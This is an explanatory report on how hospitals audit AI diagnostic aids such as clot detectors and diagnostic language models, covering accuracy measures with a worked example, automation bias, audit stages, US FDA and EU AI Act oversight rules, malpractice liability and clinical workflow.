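# Auditing AI diagnostic aids when a physician makes the final decision

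## What these tools do and what an audit of them is

A diagnostic aid is software that gives a physician a finding, a risk score or a list of possible diagnoses and leaves the diagnosis to the physician. Hospitals use such software to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays, to estimate which patients are developing a dangerous infection and, more recently, to propose diagnoses from a written case history. Radiology, the specialty that reads medical images, has more of these products than any other field. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed more than 1,600 AI devices onto the market.

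The physician has the formal authority to accept, change or reject the output of all these tools. An audit is a structured examination of whether a tool, as a particular hospital or clinic uses it, is safe and does what its maker claims. If the software decided alone, an auditor would only need to compare its answers with the correct ones. Because a physician makes the final decision, a wrong answer may or may not harm a patient, so the auditor also has to find out whether it does.

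### Four kinds of diagnostic aid

Image-detection software marks suspected abnormalities, such as a nodule on an X-ray or a clot on a CT scan. A radiologist looks at the same image, decides whether the abnormality is real and writes the report that the treating team acts on. The evidence for and against the mark is in the image, so the radiologist can check it directly, given enough time.

Triage software moves scans with a suspected emergency to the top of the reading queue, or alerts a specialist. FDA's *Product Classification* describes a device that prioritises time-sensitive images for clinicians to review, and under the FDA's full definition the device passes on nothing from its analysis "other than triage and notification". The radiologist still reads every scan and makes every diagnosis, but the software affects the order in which scans are read. If it leaves a scan with a clot at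 the back of the queue, the patient waits without any physician having decided that they should.

A risk score is a number that software computes from a patient's records, such as the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of a program that predicts heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The physician decides how to respond to the score, for example by ordering a test, starting treatment or waiting, but has no image to check it against. If the software raises an alert only above some threshold, the physician may never make a decision about the patients who score below it.

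Large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, can propose diagnoses and next steps from a case history. The physician chooses from these suggestions, edits them or rejects them. An auditor has to decide early what counts as a correct answer, since a list that ranks the right diagnosis fifth is neither clearly correct nor clearly wrong. Regulators are still working out their approach. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

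In each case some of the physician's work shifts from producing a diagnosis to checking one. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician "the final filter" and warns that the arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a 2021 ethics paper, similarly suggests that a junior doctor in a crowded emergency department may not be the one deciding, even though the usual description is that the system advises and the professional decides.

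### Measuring accuracy: a worked example

Suppose a hospital runs image-detection software on the CT scans of 1,000 patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, and 150 of them have a clot. This share, the prevalence, is realistic. *Applications of artificial intelligence in computed tomography imaging for phenotyping pulmonary hypertension* cites a cohort of 1,202 patients in which it was 15.8%.

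Sensitivity is the share of true clots that the tool flags. At a sensitivity of 0.88, the tool flags 132 of the 150 clots and misses 18. Specificity is the share of clot-free scans that the tool leaves unflagged. At a specificity of 0.86, it leaves 731 of the 850 clot-free scans unflagged and wrongly flags 119.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 132 | 119 | 251 |
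| Tool does not flag it | 18 | 731 | 749 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A radiologist reading a scan knows whether the tool flagged it (the row) but not whether the patient has a clot (the column), so she needs measures calculated along the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 132 out of 251, or about 53%, so nearly half the flags are wrong. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that have no clot, here 731 out of 749, or about 98%.

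Predictive values change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had a clot, the same tool would catch 44 of them and raise 133 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 25%. High prevalence had the opposite effect when Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, tested a product at three hospitals in Xinjiang, China. At the largest, sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.81, worse than in the example, but 77% of the flags were right because 150 of the 345 patients had a clot. A hospital where clots are less common cannot assume that 77% of its own flags would be right. In *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) object for similar reasons to studies that rely on a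 single summary figure. They want measures chosen to suit the tool's job, whether that is screening, triage, second reading or confirming a diagnosis.

The 0.88 and 0.86 match the pooled results of *Deep learning for pulmonary embolism detection on computed tomography pulmonary angiogram*, a 2021 meta-analysis of retrospective studies, most of them with a high risk of bias. Products on sale now do better. *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (DePry, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies of FDA-cleared clot detectors and found a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of about 98%. On the example's 1,000 scans, that would mean roughly 140 clots caught and 17 false alarms. Sensitivity in the individual studies ranged from 80% to 97%, and five of the six tested the same product. The example uses the older figures because they produce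 enough missed clots and false alarms to follow.

Most such tools compute a score for each scan and flag those that score above a threshold, called the operating point. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold without changing the model, so that sensitivity falls to 0.80 and specificity rises to 0.94. False alarms drop from 119 to 51 and about 70% of flags are now correct, but the tool misses 30 clots, 12 more than before. A developer may fix the operating point in advance, but Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, point out that it may need tuning for a particular site. Whether this trade is good depends partly on the radiologist, because one who would have found those 12 clots anyway benefits from fewer interruptions, while one who skims unflagged scans puts 12 more patients at risk.

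All these counts depend on knowing which patients have a clot. The reference standard is the best available determination of the true diagnosis, and for lung clots it is usually another reading by radiologists. Three of the six studies that DePry and colleagues pooled took the original radiology report as the truth, so a clot that the report missed and the tool found would count as a false alarm. Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, checked the diagnoses more carefully for a tool that looks for clots on scans ordered for other reasons. Two radiologists independently reviewed the scans that the tool had flagged and a random sample of 200 of the 5,042 it had not, and a third settled their disagreements. Sampling reduces the work but makes the count of misses less certain, because most unflagged scans never get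 a second reading. Tudi and colleagues left out scans on which their three senior radiologists could not reach a confident verdict. This makes the reference standard firmer but excludes the hardest cases, where a physician might most want help.

### Relying on the tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The FDA guidance distinguishes two forms in medicine: errors of commission, in which the physician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which the physician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

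In the example, each of the 119 false alarms could lead to an error of commission, in which the radiologist reports a clot that does not exist and the patient takes blood thinners unnecessarily. Each of the 18 missed clots could lead to an error of omission, in which the radiologist sees no flag, looks less closely and sends the patient home.

A physician and a tool can make the same mistake without automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use the automated cue as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing". A radiologist who studies a scan carefully and still agrees with a false alarm has made an error of judgement that she might have made without any software. To distinguish this error from automation bias, an auditor needs to know what the radiologist would have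 concluded on her own.

Heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make automation bias more likely, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says countermeasures can reduce it but not reliably eliminate it. A more reliable tool may make the problem worse. AHRQ describes automation complacency, or poor monitoring of a system, as a particular danger when errors are so rare that people stop looking for them. LLMs could add to this because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

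Under-reliance is the opposite failing, in which the physician rejects or discounts the tool's output when it is right. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, another review from October 2026, calls it algorithm aversion and links it to opaque systems, a lost sense of autonomy and social norms. Experience could also produce it. A radiologist who has learned that almost half the flags are wrong has some reason to dismiss the next one, which may point to a clot that she overlooked. An auditor therefore can't judge an override, meaning a final decision that differs from the tool's output, without knowing whether the physician or the tool was right. The radiologist spares a patient needless treatment when she overrides one of the 119 false alarms, but she can leave a clot untreated if the flag is one of the 132 correct ones.

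### What sets an audit apart, and who carries it out

*Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026), a review focused on fairness, uses "auditing" to mean the structured assessment of an AI system against criteria such as bias, accuracy and regulatory compliance. Regulators, clinical trial researchers and hospital quality teams also examine AI diagnostic aids, and their work overlaps with an audit but does not replace it.

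Regulatory clearance determines whether a company may sell a device. Most AI devices in the United States go through the 510(k) route, which Mesko describes as a streamlined process for products similar to existing ones. Clearance concerns the product in general, and regulators often grant it without any trial in patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and for 3 of those, researchers had evaluated outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search will have missed some unregistered studies, but almost certainly far fewer than a thousand.

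A clinical trial compares what happens to patients with and without the tool, ideally after assigning them at random. It can establish that the tool helped the people who took part. An audit examines how the tool performs with one hospital's scanners, patients and staff, and reviews individual errors that a trial would average away. It has a defined scope, a set of test cases and a written conclusion. In routine monitoring, someone continuously tracks the number of alarms, or how often the tool and the final report disagree, and watches for drift. An audit can supply the baseline for later monitoring, and an odd monitoring result is a good reason to hold another audit.

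It is less clear who should carry out an audit. A developer can audit its own product and knows the model, but it has a stake in the result. Hospital staff who had no part in building the product can also audit it. They know their patients but can seldom look inside the software. Ambrogio and colleagues describe how medical physicists and radiologists at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, tested a commercial product on their own scans. Rebocho and colleagues also include independent third parties, which they value because outside validation creates trust. Liu and colleagues note that auditing requires computational and clinical skills that medical schools do not teach together. They also report a recommendation from the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists that every imaging practice appoint a responsible radiologist to audit its AI tools regularly.

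### The stages of a medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues propose an audit procedure adapted from Raji and colleagues' general framework for internal AI audits. The procedure has five stages and ends with a plan for the next audit. At most stages, the developer, who can change the model, has different tasks from the user, who can change only the circumstances in which it is used.

| Stage | Developer | Hospital or other user |
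|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use and anticipates the impact | Checks its own plans against the intended use and defines the impact it wants |
| Mapping | Lists known risks from published and unpublished evidence and from knowledge of the training data | Lists known risks from published evidence and maps the clinical task before and after the tool |
| Collecting documents and data | Describes the training and test data | Describes the data from its own use of the tool |
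| Testing | Analyses errors, compares subgroups and tries adversarial inputs | Analyses errors and compares subgroups; tries adversarial inputs where possible |
| Reflection | Retrains the model, moves the threshold, or changes the workflow or intended use | Adds human oversight, limits the use or withdraws the tool |

To scope an audit, the auditor needs statements of the tool's intended use and intended impact. The intended use covers what the tool is for, in which patients and under whose supervision. The intended impact is what should improve as a result, and the hospital is better placed to define it. One hospital may buy a clot detector to shorten the wait for treatment and another to catch clots that tired readers overlook, and a tool could succeed at the first while failing at the second. The auditor also names the outcomes that must never occur.

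Mapping covers the people and resources for the audit, the conditions the tool needs to work, and the clinical pathway around it, including existing safeguards for catching errors. The auditor then ranks the risks using failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each step of a process could go wrong.

The documents to collect include descriptions of the datasets, a diagram of how data reach the tool, a summary of the model and the results of earlier evaluations. Liu and colleagues give the complete training data a low priority, because errors on training cases often bear little relation to errors in use. They do not insist on the code either, because an auditor who can submit new cases and see the output gets most of the benefit, and they urge developers to make this possible. Hospitals do not routinely record the true diagnosis for each case from daily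 use, so the auditor may have to rely on incident reports and user feedback.

In testing, the auditor looks for common features among the tool's errors by examining them one by one, compares its performance across groups of patients and types of image, and tries worst-case inputs. Subgroups are usually small at this stage, so their results are leads to follow up in larger samples. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the tool reached it in a flawed way. For example, a tool that recognises a collapsed lung by the drain doctors have already inserted to treat it fails on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

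In the reflection stage, the hospital decides whether to keep using the tool. It can agree in advance on a hard-stop threshold, the minimum performance below which it withdraws the tool immediately. The auditor shares a written report with developers and users and passes errors on to regulators. These include errors that someone caught in time, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that caught them.

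Additional human oversight, one of the remedies in the user's column, makes sense for software that has been running with little of it. But with a diagnostic aid, a physician is already supposed to be checking the output. An auditor who finds that a clot detector does badly in some group of patients, and recommends that radiologists look harder at that group, is relying on a safeguard without knowing how well it works.

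### What remains unsettled

Rebocho and colleagues reviewed 66 documents, most of them published between 2022 and early 2026, of which 17 dealt with audits. They found no harmonised guidance on which roles an audit team must include and no formal requirement for how often to conduct internal or external audits. There is also no fixed pass mark, because the acceptable level of error varies with the tool's purpose, the disease and the patients. They cite a survey in which 54% of member states in the World Health Organization's European region had an agency that assesses and approves AI for health, and fewer had one that monitors it after deployment. Their search centred on fairness and may have missed guidance that uses other terms. Even so, a hospital that wants to audit its clot detector today largely chooses its own team, schedule and standard.

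Liu and colleagues ask the auditor to map how users behave, but the tests they describe examine the algorithm's output. These tests measure standalone accuracy, which is how often the tool is right when no physician is involved. Patients receive the decision of a physician who works with the tool in a particular workflow, so an auditor also needs the physicians' unaided accuracy, which is how often they are right without the tool, and their aided accuracy, which is how often they are right with it.

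The three can differ widely. At the largest hospital in the study by Tudi and colleagues, the tool alone caught 81% of clots, radiologists alone 87%, and radiologists with the tool 95%. Nobody could have predicted the 95% from the tool's 81%. The improvement over unaided reading can't all be credited to the tool, because the radiologists had already read the scans without it, and a second look may help by itself. Workflow matters just as much. DePry and colleagues describe a hospital that introduced a clot detector without training staff or changing its procedures. The detector's measured performance was good enough, but reports did not go out sooner and patients did not start treatment sooner.

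Suppose three radiologists each read the example's 1,000 scans with the same software. The first copies the flags, and so misses 18 clots and reports 119 that do not exist. The second ignores the flags, so the software has no effect on the diagnoses. The third reads every scan in full and then rechecks those where the tool disagrees with her. If she judges those correctly, she misses only the clots that both she and the tool failed to see. An audit of the tool alone would report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86 in all three cases.

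## What the law assumes about the physician's review

Lawmakers, like auditors, can't observe the physicians who partly determine how a diagnostic aid affects patients. In the United States, Congress exempted some software from device regulation on the condition that a physician can check its recommendations. The European Union regulates most diagnostic AI regardless of who makes the final decision, and it requires developers and hospitals to make human oversight possible. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to judge how the physician used the software's output. Each approach rests on assumptions about how physicians use software, and an auditor can test those assumptions.

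### The US exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain medical software from the legal definition of a device. This software needs no FDA clearance, so its maker can sell it to hospitals without showing the agency any evidence of accuracy. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its clinical decision support guidance, revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies use it to predict which products the agency will regulate.

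Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
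4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, and the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The fourth criterion makes the physician's review part of the legal test. If the software passes, her check takes the place of the agency's. To meet the criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker disclose the following in the software or its labelling:

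- the purpose of the software, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- with each output, the relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data.

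With this information, a physician could judge whether her patients resemble those in the developer's studies, and whether a recommendation relies on a blood test that was never done. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant facts first to avoid information overload. It says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion, which is the closest the FDA comes in the guidance to requesting evidence about real users.

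The FDA treats two of its example programs for follow-up after mammography differently. One uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (some mutations in this gene greatly raise the risk of breast cancer). It recommends that the physician consider more frequent mammograms or an extra ultrasound scan, and it is exempt as long as the physician can review the basis for the recommendation. The other uses the medical record, including the latest mammography report, to list follow-up options after an annual mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its use is not urgent. The FDA still classes it as a device because the physician cannot tell what information it considers, whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

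This distinction does not depend on accuracy. The second program could be the more accurate of the two, and its developer could apparently change its classification by disclosing more, without changing the model or how any physician works.

### Urgent decisions and single answers

The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts future heart and circulatory events, but a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours is a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device.

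This rule depends on the task the maker describes. A physician at the end of an overbooked clinic may have as little time to examine a routine suggestion as an emergency physician has to examine an alarm. An auditor therefore has to measure review time in the workflow where the physician uses the aid.

The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. Previously, exempt software could only offer a list, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The agency still considers software to fail the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly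 improbable".

Before the physician sees anything, the software determines whether to show her one diagnosis or several. If it shows only one, she has to think of other possibilities without a list to remind her. An auditor can collect the cases in which the software offered only one diagnosis and count how often the patient turned out to have something else.

An LLM that proposes diagnoses from a written case history might fit this description, because it does not need to analyse images or signals. It is harder to tell whether a physician could review the basis for its suggestions. An LLM can give reasons when asked, but an auditor would have to check whether a physician can verify them against the patient's record or a guideline.

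### Why image-reading software is still a device

Software that analyses a scan fails the first criterion, however carefully a radiologist checks the result. The FDA counts such software as a device if it highlights abnormalities, or even if it only ranks possible diagnoses based on an abnormality's appearance. In another FDA example, a program that drafts a summary for a radiology report is a device if it analyses the image to generate the findings itself, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if the program works from findings the radiologist has written.

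Whether software is exempt therefore depends on the type of input and has little to do with how well a physician can check the output. A radiologist can check a flag against the scan more easily than a physician can check a risk score, yet the radiologist's software gets more regulatory scrutiny. The extra scrutiny is defensible because nobody can easily trace how an algorithm turned millions of pixels into a finding, and the FDA had regulated such products for years before the exemption existed.

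A hospital that audits its clot detector can start with the evidence behind the product's clearance. If it audits an exempt program, it may have only what the developer chose to disclose, and its audit could be the first outside test of the program's accuracy.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, such as hospitals, who use them. Its most demanding rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). A tool is not exempt from these rules just because a physician makes the final decision.

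The European Commission's *Article 14*, which contains the current human oversight provision, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which include every diagnostic aid.

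Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse this mention of automation bias and find that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. They also describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can warn about automation bias in a manual or a training video, but it does not set the radiologist's workload. Awareness may not be enough either, since a radiologist who can define automation bias could still follow a false alarm.

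The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties as a deployer. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where it controls them. These logs are useful to an auditor but may not be enough, because they could show when the software flagged a scan without showing what the radiologist concluded. An auditor who wants to compare the two has to match the logs with the radiology reports before the hospital deletes either.

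### When the European rules take effect

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, both articles now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The AI Act otherwise still applies directly to medical devices. The amendments moved machinery to a separate list of products, for which requirements will come through the machinery rules, but left medical devices on their existing list. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that assess medical devices in Europe, confirms this reading. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament had wanted to move the AI requirements into the device rules, but the Council, which represents the member states, prevailed.

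By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where the device rules already give equal or better protection. It can then limit certain duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26. The Commission could therefore reduce what a developer must do to make oversight possible without changing the hospital's duty to organise that oversight.

The European Union also made an exception for systems already on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exception covers later copies of the same model. A hospital could install a clot detector in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 because the maker first sold that model in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a public hospital's duties could depend on whether it counts as a public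 authority.

The position may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament is due to vote on the revision this month. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants the current AI Act regime to continue. Hospitals must support the AI literacy of their staff, but since July they have not had to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

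### How malpractice law judges the physician

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent physician in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it. A software recommendation does not replace that standard. A radiologist can be negligent for following a false alarm that a competent colleague would have recognized as false, and can avoid liability for dismissing a correctly flagged clot if it was so faint that a competent colleague would have dismissed it too.

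A physician who departs from usual practice on the software's advice risks liability if the advice is wrong. Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this risk gives physicians a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they already intended to do. The incentive may weaken as AI becomes part of usual practice, because ignoring the software could then count as departing from it.

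*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how lay people assign blame when a radiologist misses an abnormality. Participants acted as jurors and read a short account of a radiologist being sued for such a miss. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged a missed brain bleed and 682 a missed cancer. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the account. One did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether the participant learned its error rate.

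| Version of the case | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the abnormality, radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI, or AI also missed the abnormality | 50–56% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |

The figures come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when she had contradicted a correct AI finding. Agreeing with the AI did not protect her significantly more than having no AI, unless participants also learned its false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that do contain the abnormality. AuntMinnie reports that disclosing error rates also softened judgements of radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

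An audit can supply these rates. In the worked example, the false omission rate is about 2.4%, and 47% of the flags are wrong. A radiologist accused of ignoring a correct flag would want the jury to know how often the flags are wrong.

The study is a limited guide to real trials. Participants had less information than a real jury, which would also hear from experts and deliberate. Both cases involved a missed abnormality, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm that led to unnecessary treatment.

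Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 participants in which workflow also affected blame. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient fared no better in the second version. But reading the scan first gives an auditor a record of the radiologist's unaided conclusion, though it requires her to look at the scan a second time.

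### Can a reviewer take the blame for a system she does not control?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame when an automated system fails even though they had limited control over it. A physician could end up in this position. The developer builds the model, and the hospital chooses the product, the threshold and the number of scans each radiologist must read, but the radiologist signs the report. After an injury, her decision is the easiest to find, and if she is held responsible, the developer and the hospital have less reason to correct their own mistakes.

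Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, the maker of a drug or medical device can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their physician. If courts apply the doctrine to diagnostic software, a developer that has disclosed its product's weaknesses could cite the physician's role in its defence.

The reply is that a physician usually has more control than the argument suggests. A radiologist can open the scan, compare it with earlier ones, ask a colleague or request another test. Patients rely on her to do this, and liability gives her a reason to keep doing it even when the software is nearly always right. The standard of care also takes circumstances into account, and patients can sue hospitals and manufacturers too. Some writers would avoid the question of fault altogether. A 2021 ethics paper, for example, argues for no-fault compensation.

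Both sides could be right about different hospitals. The reply is convincing where the radiologist has the images, enough time and real freedom to disagree. It is much weaker where the hospital has raised her quota because the software is supposed to save time, or where she has to justify every override to a manager. An auditor should find out which conditions apply before recommending that physicians take more responsibility for checking.

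### Whether review happens and works

The FDA looks at what a maker intends and discloses, and the AI Act mainly concerns what people are able and authorised to do. Courts examine actual conduct in malpractice cases, but only one case at a time and after someone sues. An organisation can therefore satisfy a rule with documents that show little about daily practice.

| Legal assumption | What can satisfy the rule | What an auditor has to find out |
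|---|---|---|
| The physician can review the basis of a recommendation (FDA) | Labelling that describes the inputs, method and validation | Whether physicians open this information and can explain the basis of a recent recommendation |
| She has time to review it (FDA) | An intended use that is not time-critical | How much time she has on an ordinary shift and how much she spends |
| She does not rely primarily on it (FDA) | A product designed to support her own judgement | Whether her conclusions differ from those she would reach without the tool |
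| She stays aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Warnings and instructions | Whether she notices wrong outputs |
| She can override the output (Article 14) | A way to reject or disregard it | How often she overrides it, how often she is right and what it costs her |
| The hospital assigns competent, supported people (Article 26) | Named staff and training records | Whether this is also true at night and for temporary staff |

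Interviews and records can answer some of these questions. Researchers run experiments with deliberately incorrect outputs to learn whether physicians notice the errors.

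## Mapping who decides what in the clinical workflow

A hospital's written procedure may name the physician who makes a diagnosis, but someone else may act on the tool's output before she does. An auditor therefore has to follow real cases from the order for a test to the treatment. In the mapping stage of their audit, Liu and colleagues check the steps before the tool is used for anything that makes its errors more likely, such as atypical images, and the steps afterward for the harm those errors could do.

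### Following a case from order to treatment

*Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) examines how a UK hospital checks feeding tubes that staff insert through the nose into the stomach. Feeding can kill the patient if the tube is in a lung, so staff often confirm its position on a chest X-ray. The researchers interviewed 15 people about this process and several AI tools that might help with it.

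Radiologists were expected to be the main users, but in intensive care the ward doctors check the feeding tube's position on the X-ray themselves and record whether feeding is safe. They do not wait for the official report, which can take more than seven days. On the same hospital's stroke ward, junior doctors are not allowed to assess these X-rays and depend on a senior colleague or the official report. Software that moved X-rays showing misplaced tubes to the top of the reporting queue might therefore help stroke patients but make little difference in intensive care, where an auditor who observed only radiologists would miss most of the decisions.

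For a clot detector, the auditor can take a sample of recent cases, including some from nights and weekends, and record for each:

1. who ordered the scan and why
2. when the scan entered the queue, when the tool produced its output and when someone first opened the images
3. who saw the output, and whether they saw it before, during or after looking at the images
4. who first acted on the result, for example by starting blood thinners
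5. who signed the report and when.

The fourth item shows who decided in practice. If an emergency physician receives the alert and starts treatment before the radiologist opens the scan, the radiologist can only stop treatment that has already begun. At each step, the auditor also records whether the tool affects what the physician sees, when she sees it, or whether anyone looks at all. Most tools fit one or more of five arrangements.

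| Arrangement | Tool errors the physician can still correct | Tool errors she cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| She judges first, then sees the output | False alarms and misses, because she has already read the case without help | Errors that she also makes herself |
| She sees the case and the output together | Any error she notices in the images or records | Errors she overlooks because the output has directed her attention elsewhere |
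| The tool sorts the queue | A wrong suggestion, once she opens the scan | The delay to an urgent scan that the tool did not flag |
| The tool decides how many physicians read a case | Errors that the remaining reader notices | Errors that only the missing reader would have noticed |
| She signs off a finished AI assessment later | Faulty reasoning that is visible in the assessment | Questions the AI never asked, and treatment the patient has already had |

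### Judging before or after seeing the output

When the physician judges first, a correct flag can help her catch a diagnosis she missed. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments 20 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The doctors first gave their own opinion, then saw the software's annotation and stated whether they would order a CT scan. In the subtle cases, they initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the correct flag, they chose a CT scan in 211 of these (62%) but not in the other 128. The study included only X-rays that the software had read correctly, so it did not measure how often these doctors would have abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. The doctors were also stating intentions in a survey, and 30% of their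 paired answers were logically inconsistent.

Showing the output together with the case is quicker to organise and may work well. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which simultaneous review outperformed a sequential hand-off between AI and clinician. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports large gains over unaided diagnosis with both arrangements, but junior specialists used one and residents the other, so any difference between the two could come from the physicians' training rather than the order. However, simultaneous display leaves auditors no record of the physician's unaided conclusion.

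Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order in which the physician and the model give their diagnoses. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted them into the model with the case. In both groups the model could then compare the two sets of answers and criticise each. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer graded its diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

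Physicians scored 75% with ordinary sources, 82% when the model gave a second opinion and 85% when it answered first. The model alone scored about 90%, which was not significantly different from either aided group's score. The 3-percentage-point gap between the two orders had a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so this result does not show that order is unimportant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

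The 75% came from the second group's own first answers, so some of the group's improvement could be due to a second look at the case. After seeing the model's output, the group scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lower in 12.

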